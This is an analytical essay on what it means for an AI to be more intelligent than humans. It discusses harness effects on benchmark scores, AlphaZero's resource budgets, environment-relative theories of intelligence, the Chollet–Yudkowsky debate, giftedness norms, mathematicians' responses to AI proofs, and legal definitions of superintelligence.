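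One way to test whether two minds differ only in speed is to give the slower one more time and see if it catches up. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested a case where extra time would not be enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

The test is harder to apply between humans and machines, because people tire, forget and die. Reading the 17-million-line Riemann proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. No one could read a proof a hundred times longer in a lifetime, even if every line were easy. Being able to follow such a proof is also different from being able to find it, since most mathematicians understand many proofs they would never have discovered.

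### Is better equipment the same as more intelligence?

Some critics think "superintelligence" is the wrong word for machines that would have faster processors, larger memories and the ability to run many copies at once, but would carry out the same mental operations as people. They argue that such machines would be better equipped than people but no more intelligent, just as a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone without being a genius.

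People usually reply that memory and speed also separate gifted people from others. If a pupil solves in ten minutes what takes her classmates an hour, and keeps the whole problem in her head, her teachers call her intelligent rather than better equipped. The Wechsler test measures working memory and processing speed, and both count towards IQ. Anyone who counts these advantages in people needs a reason for ignoring them in machines. A calculator's narrowness already explains why nobody calls it intelligent despite its speed, so the calculator doesn't provide a good reason.

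The objection is more persuasive when someone else designed the equipment to do part of the thinking. Software around a model, usually called a harness, can greatly change its results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model with a harness called Schema. They used more reasoning to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which would raise the score somewhat but can't explain most of the difference.

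Some harness features only remove a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes for the same model, Sol: keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but with these changes Sol completed all six. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it, but they could remember their earlier thinking, so letting the model do the same makes the comparison fairer.

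Schema goes further by making the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. People devised this method, so they deserve some of the credit, as Block's programmers did. But the method contains no answers to particular games, and the model still has to work out the rules of each one. It deserves credit for doing so, just as a student who learns the scientific method from a teacher gets credit for the discoveries she makes with it.

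The equipment objection is therefore right that a large lead in performance may come entirely from speed, memory or a good method. But the lead is still real, and it can still be a lead in intelligence by the standards people apply to each other.

### The same contest on four budgets

Whether a human or a machine is better at learning can depend on which resource both get in equal amounts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Suppose a grandmaster trained for five hours a day over ten years, and played or studied 100,000 games. The grandmaster would have used far more time than AlphaZero but far fewer games.

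| Equal budget | What each side gets | Stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nine hours | AlphaZero |
| Data | 100,000 games | Grandmaster |
| Energy | What the grandmaster used in ten years | AlphaZero, or a close contest |
| No limit | Unlimited time and memory | Neither |

A human learner is still a beginner after nine hours. If AlphaZero trained on only 100,000 games, about 0.2% of its actual training, it would finish in little more than a minute and play terribly.

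Energy is harder to judge because the result depends on whether we count the grandmaster's whole body or only the brain. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips, which at about 40 watts each used 1,800 kilowatt-hours in nine hours. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, which adds up to about the same amount over the grandmaster's 18,250 hours of training. With the same energy, AlphaZero could therefore complete its training and win. If we count only the brain, which uses about 20 watts, AlphaZero would have to stop training after less than two hours, and the match would be much closer.

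The last row holds because chess has a finite number of positions. With unlimited time and paper, a grandmaster could work out every possible continuation and play perfectly. So could a patient beginner, or a simple program that searched every line. Without a limit on time or memory, none of them would be superior at chess, even though computers easily beat grandmasters under ordinary limits.

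## Does intelligence belong to the agent alone or to the agent in its environment?

The winner of the chess contest depends on the budget, and the ranking of agents can depend on their environment in the same way. People draw conclusions of different strength from this. The weakest is that performance depends on the environment. A stronger one is that an ability makes sense only relative to environments, so "she is good at finding her way" is incomplete until someone says where. The strongest is that intelligence belongs to the agent and its environment together, not to the agent alone.

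### When a change of place changes the ranking

Obviously performance depends on the environment, but this does little harm to the idea that one mind can simply be superior to another. Noise may make everybody worse at arithmetic and leave the order as it was. Here are invented scores for three people doing the same sums in two places:

| | Exam room | Market stall |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90 | 60 |
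| Omar | 70 | 50 |
| Pia | 40 | 85 |

Nora beats Omar in both places, so we can call her better at sums than him without naming the place. We can't do that with Nora and Pia, whose ranking depends on the place. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the place depends on the person. Testers only need to hold the environment constant if most people are like Nora and Omar, but if many are like Pia, a claim about ability has to include the place.

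In *Adaptive Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2021) describes intelligence as an interaction between person, task and situation rather than a trait inside the person. On his view, a quiet exam room is just one more situation, and no test is free of culture. Much of the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations, comes from puzzles about abstract shapes that were supposed to be culture-free. He points out that Western schools train children to think about such shapes. In *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, Sternberg (2022) notes that the test-builder David Wechsler also thought intelligence lay largely in adapting to the environment.

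*Academic and practical intelligence* (Grigorenko, Meier and colleagues, 2004) reviews several real cases. Brazilian street children often failed on paper at arithmetic they could do while trading. Among shoppers in California, skill at finding the cheapest size of a product was unrelated to scores on a written test of much the same sums. In a milk-processing plant, the workers who assembled orders were the least educated people there, but they routinely did the job better than the office staff who stood in for them. The assemblers had practised the job and the office staff had not, which weakens this evidence. Practice explains less about the shoppers, who were all used to shopping.

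The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built his theory of *ecological rationality* around such cases. In this theory, the quality of a rule of thumb depends on the environment where it is used. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all of the Germans. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and picked the city they recognised. This works because people hear more about large cities than small ones, but it would fail for Chernobyl, which is famous and tiny. The theory doesn't imply that the environment is part of the student's mind, and we can still say that the Germans did better.

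Oldenburg and colleagues count Gigerenzer among the pluralists about intelligence, but their definition of pluralism goes further than his view. They describe pluralism and its rival, realism, without arguing for either. Realists hold that one process underlies all intelligence, that scientists can discover it, and that systems can in principle be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. Mixed views are common. A researcher may believe in a single process and still test abilities one at a time, because nobody has a universal test.

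Realists say, for example, that desert ants and people solve the same problem, getting home, by different methods. Pluralists answer that an outside observer has read "the same problem" into two quite different kinds of behaviour. The realists seem to have the better argument. A biologist could release an ant and a mouse at equal distances from their nests and record which gets back more reliably. The result would depend on the terrain, so the biologist should specify it, but that doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

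### Herbal medicine in a Kenyan village

The best-known evidence that test scores can fail to reflect a local ability concerns children of the Luo people in western Kenya. Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, reports a study he did with Elena Grigorenko and others of 43 boys and 42 girls aged 12 to 15. At any given time, the overwhelming majority of the children in their village had parasitic infections. Most had no access to Western antiparasitic drugs, which their parents could not have afforded, according to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*. Instead, they treated themselves or others with herbs about once a week. The researchers therefore wrote a test of whether a child could identify the herbal medicines and knew where they came from, what they were for and how much to give.

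Sternberg (2002) reports in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* that the children also took Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a set of picture puzzles that test abstract reasoning, and vocabulary tests in English and Dholuo, their home language. Scores on the herbal test did not correlate with scores on the puzzles, but they correlated negatively with vocabulary scores, so children who knew more about herbs tended to know fewer words. The pattern held after allowing for the families' social and economic status.

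The anthropologists on the team suggested an explanation. Most children dropped out of school and went on to farm or do other work that made little use of schooling, so many families cared more about local knowledge. A child who spent time learning about herbs had less time for schoolwork, and vice versa.

The study shows that an academic test would be a poor way to choose who should treat an infection in that village. It is much weaker evidence against a general ability, because the team's own explanation is compatible with one. Suppose one child can learn ten facts a day and spends a fifth of her time on herbs and the rest on school, while another can learn eight and spends four fifths of his time on herbs. Each day she learns two facts about herbs and eight at school, while he learns 6.4 about herbs and 1.6 at school, so the faster learner knows less about herbs. If children differ more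 in how they spend their time than in how fast they learn, the two kinds of score will correlate negatively even though both depend on a single learning ability.

A critic could also say that the herbal test measures knowledge rather than intelligence. Sternberg replies that all intelligence tests measure some form of developing expertise. This is a fair answer for vocabulary, but less convincing for the picture puzzles, which give a child little to memorise.

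The puzzle scores may have been unreliable for another reason. In Tanzania, Sternberg's team gave reasoning tests to 358 schoolchildren, taught them relevant skills for five to ten minutes per test, and tested them again. Scores before and after the lesson correlated at only about 0.3, compared with 0.8 in a group that had no lesson, so the teaching had changed how the children ranked. If the Luo children found the puzzles just as unfamiliar, their scores may be a poor measure of how well they reason. The Luo sample was also small, and with 85 children, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.2 in either direction.

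The villagers' own idea of intelligence partly overlapped with what the tests measured. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, found that Luo speakers express it mainly through four words. Peers, teachers and other adults rated the children on all four, but only the ratings on *rieko* correlated with Western tests and with school results in English and mathematics.

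Grigorenko and colleagues later compared Yup'ik adolescents from remote villages and a more urban community in Alaska, 261 in all. Knowledge of everyday Yup'ik life predicted how highly peers and adults rated the adolescents on traits that the Yup'ik value. It predicted the ratings better in the villages, especially among boys. The same knowledge apparently mattered more in the villages than in the urban community, which is consistent with ecological rationality.

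### Otto in Manhattan

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, defend the boldest of the three claims. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context", never to the agent alone. Some dispositions clearly do belong only to a whole. A battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light any bulb that someone screws in, but they won't if any of the three is missing.

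Their main example, adapted from a famous one by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is in Manhattan without any aids and eventually reaches the Metropolitan Museum, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his car. Otto and Wotto have the same illness and equally little help, so the difference in how well they find their way must come from the street grid.

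Barack and Jaegle use the philosophical idea of a *fink* to argue that the grid is *part* of what navigates. A fink is something that removes a disposition at the moment of testing, such as a device that makes a wire go dead whenever anyone connects it to a battery. They argue that nothing can be its own fink, so if a thing fails its test when nothing interferes, either it never had the disposition or we have drawn its boundary in the wrong place. An agent without suitable surroundings fails the test, so the boundary has to include some of the surroundings.

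But needing something doesn't make it part of you. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle raise this objection, call it profound, and answer it by excluding whatever the agent needs for every type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and solve equations, so they leave oxygen out of the system. The street grid helps with navigation in particular, so they include it.

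This rule seems to exclude language along with oxygen, because language helps with almost everything people do. Yet Barack and Jaegle list language among the things that can make up an agent's context. They acknowledge that the rule won't settle every case.

A simpler description is that Otto can find his way only where there is a street grid, and that this is a fact about Otto. A glass needs a hard floor to break on, but we still call the glass fragile, not the glass and the floor together. Barack and Jaegle accept that treating "intelligent" as relative to a context would capture many of their cases. Their bolder claim applies most naturally to equipment that does some of the thinking, such as Notto's notebook or the harness around an AI model, since a score that a model gets with a harness belongs to the pair.

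They also argue that intelligence is incommensurable between agents. They imagine Fred, who has spent decades mastering stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George, who in the year 3000 presses buttons on a machine that makes tool parts. Fred has more skill, but George makes far better products. Even if both had grown up in George's world, Fred might not outdo George. His success also depended on family connections, steady hands and a willingness to obey a master for years, which might not help him there.

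Even so, Barack and Jaegle allow people to say that one agent in its context does better than another at a given task, by a given measure. People can therefore still call an agent superior if they specify the context, the task and the measure. A fair comparison of Fred and George would need four results, one for each man in each world. If Fred did better in both worlds, calling him superior across the two would be consistent with *Extended Intelligence*.

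### What tools, culture and institutions contribute

Tools can turn a hard task into several easy ones. Anyone who knows the times tables can multiply 47 by 86 on paper in four small steps, but multiplying XLVII by LXXXVI is hard even for a clever person. People inherit methods from their culture that they could not have invented in a lifetime, including the numerals. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people owe their success to a "collective brain" that accumulates knowledge over generations. Bakshi adds that individual intelligence also depends on institutions. Law, for example, lets people with conflicting aims rely on one another, and keeps rules and their interpretation fairly stable over time.

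Riemann had all three kinds of help. Leonhard Euler had connected the zeta function with prime numbers more than a century earlier, the University of Göttingen employed Riemann, and the Berlin Academy published his paper. Someone equally gifted in 1159 could not have posed the Riemann hypothesis.

These conditions explain why a mathematician could pose the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, but not why Riemann did so rather than a colleague with the same books. Surroundings can't explain a difference between two people who share them, but they may explain most of the difference between two people who don't, such as Fred and George. Comparisons between people and machines usually involve different surroundings too.

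### Chollet and Yudkowsky on what a better brain could do

In 2017, two years before he published his definition of intelligence, François Chollet argued in an essay that Good's intelligence explosion would not happen, because intelligence is situational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Much of the exchange is about what share of human ability comes from the brain.

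Chollet began with the no-free-lunch theorems, from which he concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence for specific problems. Yudkowsky's answer uses coins. One rule for predicting a coin always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts without a preference and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

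If a coin has landed heads seven times in 100, Laplace's rule gives 8/102, or about 8%, while the fixed rule still gives 73%. A person can do better still when the coin alternates between heads and tails, a pattern that Laplace's rule can't detect. Each of these predictors works for more kinds of coin than the one before. None of them beats guessing across all possible sequences, but people encounter only some of those sequences. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds here because he measures generality against the environments that the real world tends to produce. He therefore also makes ability relative to environments, though he thinks the relevant range is very wide.

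Chollet also argued that a mind needs a suitable body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that people learn to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them for. He added that children's brains rely on human company because it was always there during evolution, so we can't infer that a designed mind would need it. Chollet was right that every learner needs some experience, but this doesn't establish how much. Little would follow if, in Yudkowsky's example, an AI took three days to master an octopus's body.

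Chollet makes the most direct argument. If the brain determined how well someone solves problems, he wrote, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly alike, so the differences between people can't reveal what a very different brain could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that no human can reach the Moon.

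This is a good reply to Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that the brain matters more than the surroundings. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's view. He remarked that an air conditioner would have seemed like magic to someone in 1517, who could not have seen from its design that it would cool a house. But brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so the difference came from accumulated knowledge, as Chollet would say.

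Finally, Chollet argued that no individual human could build an AI more intelligent than a human, though civilisation as a whole might over a long time. He thought that a single AI would be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky replied that this argument needs a false general premise, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. People had refined the game of Go for many centuries before AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky wrote that if building AI is an exception, somebody has to explain why.

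How much an agent's progress depends on its environment varies by field. Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate all the experience it needs, whereas a medical researcher has to wait for patients to recover. AI research lies somewhere in between. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed up research at most fivefold. If he was even roughly right, both researchers' brains and their surroundings limit the pace of research. The Riemann proof gives some support to both views, since Claude made advances of its own but had learned from what mathematicians wrote.

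Part of the disagreement is about words. Yudkowsky noted that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and told anyone who disliked calling this an intelligence gap to "call it what you like".

### When the environment includes other players

Other agents are part of the environment too. In a zero-sum game such as noughts and crosses, where one player's gain is the other's loss, what counts as perfect play need not depend on the opponent. In other games, the best strategy depends on how the others play.

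The *centipede game* is a standard example. Two players take turns either to stop or to continue. In one version, Ann moves first and can stop at once, taking $4 and leaving $1 for Bob. Each time someone continues, both amounts double and the other player gets the chance to take the larger one. There are four moves, two each. If nobody ever stops, Ann gets $64 and Bob $16. Ann's winnings depend on both players' plans:

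| Ann's plan | Bob stops at his first chance | Bob stops at his second chance | Bob never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Stop at her second chance | $2 | $16 | $16 |
| Never stop | $2 | $8 | $64 |

Each plan is best against some version of Bob. Game theorists often reason backwards from the last move, where Bob does better to stop, taking $32 instead of $16. Ann should therefore stop just before that, Bob should stop before her, and so on back to the first move. Two players who reason like this end up with $4 and $1. In experiments, most people continue for a while and earn more.

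Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, observes that it is unclear what "superhuman" means in games of this kind. He proves that no AI can be superhuman, by his definition, if a rational human can read its code and it can't predict the human. The proof uses a long centipede game, in which the human reads the code to see when the AI will stop, and stops just before it. Ismail accepts that the same AI might be superhuman if the human couldn't read its code. Whether an AI is superhuman can therefore depend on its environment, which includes its opponent's access to its code.

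Ismail's definition also has a weakness. It counts an AI as outperformed if it earns less than the human, but in games where both sides can gain, a player can earn less than the other and still do well. For example, if Ann never stops and Bob stops at his second chance, she gets $8 to his $32, which is twice what she would have got by stopping at once.

### Does every successful adaptation count as intelligence?

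If a relational account measures each creature only against its own environment, one objection is that the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. Every living species copes where it lives, so limpets would qualify along with people. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists may learn more by asking other questions about a system, such as how efficient or innovative it is and how dangerous it is to other agents.

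One reply is that a property can be relative and still be objective and useful. Weight, for example, depends on gravity. A person with a mass of 60 kilograms weighs about 590 newtons on Earth and 97 on the Moon, and both figures are objective. Barack and Jaegle make a similar point about Otto and Wotto. Somebody has to decide how reliably a person must reach his destination before we say that he can navigate, but there may be objective reasons for choosing one threshold over another.

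Solubility suits the relational account better than weight, which is a slightly misleading comparison because whatever is heavier on Earth is also heavier on the Moon. An object's mass doesn't depend on its location, and realists think intelligent behaviour similarly reflects a property that doesn't depend on the environment. Salt dissolves in water but not in petrol, and candle wax does the opposite, so it makes no sense to ask which is more soluble in general. Chemists still find the word useful because they can compare substances in the same solvent. At room temperature, 100 millilitres of water dissolves about 36 grams of salt and 200 grams of sugar, so substances aren't all equally soluble just because each dissolves in something.

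The word "intelligent" fails to distinguish between creatures only if we test each one solely in its own environment and count survival as passing. If we give a crow and a pigeon the same latched box of food, one of them will usually open it first. Which bird did so is a matter of fact, though a pluralist can fairly object that the test reflects a human idea of what counts as a problem.

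## How do norms and institutions decide what counts as superior?

To compare the intelligence of animals, people or machines, somebody has to choose a test. Schools, prize committees, professional bodies and legislatures make many of these choices, deciding which abilities earn a title such as "gifted" or "superintelligent" and how much of each ability is enough.

### Five conditions for being called gifted

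Robert Sternberg proposed in 1993 that people call someone gifted only if they meet five conditions. His *pentagonal theory* is about how people use the label, not what giftedness really is. In *A Triarchic Approach to Giftedness* (1995), he compares giftedness to beauty, which depends on the beholder, and contrasts it with memory, which has a basis in the brain.

| Condition | What it requires | Sternberg's example of a failure |
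|---|---|---|
| Excellence | Being much better than one's peers at something | A 10-year-old with a high score for that age, judged against 15-year-olds |
| Rarity | Few peers being as good | University students who all get full marks in basic English |
| Productivity | An ability that leads, or could lead, to some product | A beauty contestant who has only her looks |
| Demonstrability | Proof of the ability on a valid test | A job candidate who gives a brilliant talk but can't answer simple questions about it |
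| Value | A society that prizes the ability | The criminal at the top of the FBI's most-wanted list |

A criminal's skill may be excellent, rare, productive and demonstrable, but most Americans still wouldn't call him gifted, though Sternberg allows that a group of thieves might.

To test the theory, Sternberg's team gave 60 short descriptions of imaginary pupils to 24 Yale students and 39 parents of gifted children. Each description included a test score, its rank within the school and the number of good independent projects the pupil had submitted. It also covered how accurate the school thought the test was, and how much it valued the test and the projects. The participants rated how likely they would be to call each pupil gifted, and how likely the school would be to do so.

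All five conditions affected the participants' own ratings. When the Yale students rated girls, for example, a rise of one standard deviation in the test score raised their own rating by 0.73 standard deviations, but the rating they expected from the school by only 0.32. They expected the school to give more weight to whether it valued the test, and none to whether the test was accurate. Together, the six facts explained 68% to 91% of the variation in ratings.

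This is good evidence that people use the five conditions when they have the relevant facts. It is weaker evidence that they use no others, because the descriptions contained hardly anything else. It also doesn't show that each condition is necessary, because the ratings were fitted well by a model that added the effects together, in which a very high score could make up for a pupil having no projects.

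### One child in three school districts

Schools have to turn such loose conditions into rules. One common rule is a cutoff on a test with national norms, such as an IQ of 130. Another uses a *local norm*, which ranks children against others in the same school or district. A third uses achievement, which a school can judge from marks, subject tests or a portfolio of work.

Imagine a girl called Maya with an IQ of 122, which puts her in about the top 7% of children nationally. Her district requires 130, so she doesn't qualify as gifted. Her family moves to a district that admits the top 5% of its own pupils. The average IQ there is 95, with the usual standard deviation of 15, so the cutoff is about 120 and Maya qualifies. If they move again to a district with the same rule but an average of 112, she needs about 137 and no longer qualifies. A district that selected on achievement might ignore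 her IQ and consider work such as her science project instead.

Maya's ability is the same throughout. The advantage of the national cutoff is that "gifted" means the same thing everywhere. The local norm makes more sense for helping children whose lessons are too easy for them, since teachers pitch lessons at the pupils they have. Sternberg thinks schools confuse excellence with rarity, partly because they can't afford to serve every child with impressive potential. He suggests setting a fixed standard of excellence and admitting as many children above it as the school has resources for.

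Schools also choose which abilities to look for. Learning classical Greek and Latin quickly was once an important sign of giftedness and now counts for less (Kaufman and Sternberg, 2008). In *Assumptions Underlying the Identification of Gifted and Talented Students*, Brown, Renzulli and colleagues (2022) surveyed American teachers and administrators about such choices because these are the people who must carry them out.

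### Applying the conditions to AI

An AI model can meet the excellence condition once somebody specifies its peers, which could be people or other models. It can also be productive, as the Riemann proof shows.

Rarity doesn't work as a test of high ability in software, for the same reason that copies of a model would distort an IQ norm. If only one model can prove a certain theorem and its owner starts ten million copies, the ability is no longer rare. One could count designs instead of copies, as people count a novel once regardless of its print run, but then a model would stop being gifted once enough rival companies caught up. Rarity matters for wages and school places, and it worked tolerably well as a sign of high ability in people because people can't be copied.

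The demonstrability condition is harder to apply to AI models than to people. When a job candidate can't answer simple questions about his talk, the audience reasonably concludes that his adviser must have prepared it. But an AI model that can't count coffee mugs may still have written its own proof, because models combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't.

Whether a model meets the value condition depends on who is judging. A bank's security team may value a model that finds flaws in software, but a hospital will not if the model exposes its records. Even people in the same field can disagree about what they value, as mathematicians and AI companies did in 2026.

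### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goals of understanding and insight.

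The declaration, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints in Romanian, describes famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a clear sign of new ideas and methods, which other mathematicians then studied at length. The medallists fear that companies will treat solutions as benchmark scores and neglect the ideas.

A sceptic could say that the mathematicians moved the standard after machines met it. For generations they gave medals, prizes and jobs to people who solved famous problems, but after machines began solving them, 25 prizewinners declared that this had never been the point. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues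 that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

The historical record mostly supports the medallists. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces their position to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. He discussed Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Thurston thought mathematicians were uneasy because they wanted to understand the proof, and that their unease had little to do with doubts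 that it was correct. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) also called human understanding the primary goal three months before the declaration, though Harris was already responding to AI.

A proxy can also lose its value while the goal stays the same. Repeating digits backwards, for example, loses its value as a test when a computer takes it, and psychologists can say so without being accused of cheating. Similarly, if solving a hard problem used to require new ideas that others could learn from, and now sometimes doesn't, mathematicians have good reason to stop treating a solution as equivalent to such ideas.

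I think the norm is principled, but the mathematicians' way of applying it may not always be. The medallists wrote that the processes leading to understanding "invariably take time and are based on human interaction". If an AI model explained its proof so well that students grasped it in an afternoon, anyone who values understanding should be delighted. A mathematician who objected because no human had done the explaining would be defending the profession, which may be worth defending but is a different goal from understanding. In either case, the norm concerns how valuable a solution is, and doesn't make humans better at finding one.

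### Who gets the credit?

Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on the work. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), the declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

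The best argument for allowing only human authors is that an author answers for the work. If a paper contains an error or a stolen idea, someone has to correct it and may lose their reputation over it. For example, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, published AI-assisted work on related equations hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work, a dispute that only people and companies can settle.

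The opposing argument is that leaving out the model misleads readers about who did what. A mathematician named as the sole author of a proof that a model mostly found will seem more able than he is. Journals could satisfy both sides by naming the people who take responsibility and separately describing what the model contributed.

None of these rules affects anyone's ability. A publisher can put a celebrity's name on a ghostwritten book, but that doesn't make the celebrity a better writer. Recognition can come long after the ability, as it did for the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

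### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a broader version of the medallists' worry in *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Noema, 2024). AI researchers once hoped to build something with a mind like a person's, but OpenAI's charter uses the term AGI for systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most work with economic value. Vallor objects to calling such systems "superhuman" because the word implies that they have exceeded what humans are. She argues that this is true only if being human consists of completing tasks efficiently. That description leaves out feeling, caring about others, moral judgement and imagining a different kind of society. She fears that people who accept the word will come to see themselves as slow machines and let others treat them that way.

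The strongest reply is that "superhuman" describes how well something performs, not what people are. A crane has superhuman strength, and nobody thinks this reduces humans to their ability to lift. People also need a word for machines that outperform them, whether or not those machines feel anything. A system that could out-plan every general would be just as dangerous without an inner life, and refusing to call it superhuman might lead people to underestimate it.

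This reply works well for claims that name a task, such as "superhuman at chess", but less well when people call a system superhuman or superintelligent without naming one, because listeners then have to guess which abilities the speaker counted. Vallor is right that economically valuable work is a poor guide to the whole of human intelligence. Her prediction that the word will change how people see themselves is plausible, but it needs its own psychological evidence.

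### Superintelligence in law

Campaigners and legislators who want to ban, control or promote superintelligence also need to define it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The signatories want a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill on data centres quotes their demand.

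The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. The system can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

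Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines this as a system that either matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a stricter first condition, that the AI exceed human performance across most domains.

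| | Better at what? | How much better? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better than all humans | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Most domains or tasks | Equal is enough | Must also be autonomous and potentially able to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | A broad range of domains or tasks | Equal is enough | None, and the power to disempower humanity is enough by itself |

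A machine that surpassed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would be a superintelligence under the campaigners' definition and Sanders and Casar's bill, but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A machine that could only design viruses, but could use them to overthrow governments, would count only under Sanders and Casar's bill. Under both bills' "match or exceed" wording, a superintelligence does not have to surpass people.

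Neither bill specifies which humans the system must match. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, some present-day models may already qualify if the standard is the median adult, but they probably don't if it is the best person in each field. This ambiguity matters more in Sanders and Casar's bill than in Bostrom's book because the bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

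Legal definitions don't have to follow ability closely. The law makes people adults at 18 because courts and shopkeepers need a clear line, even though people don't suddenly become wiser on that birthday. Hawley and Blumenthal include escape from control in their definition because they want to regulate danger, and a definition can serve that purpose without being a good account of intelligence.

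#### The US government's new name for AI

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and that "super" is much more accurate.

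The full text of Trump's order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both meet this definition.

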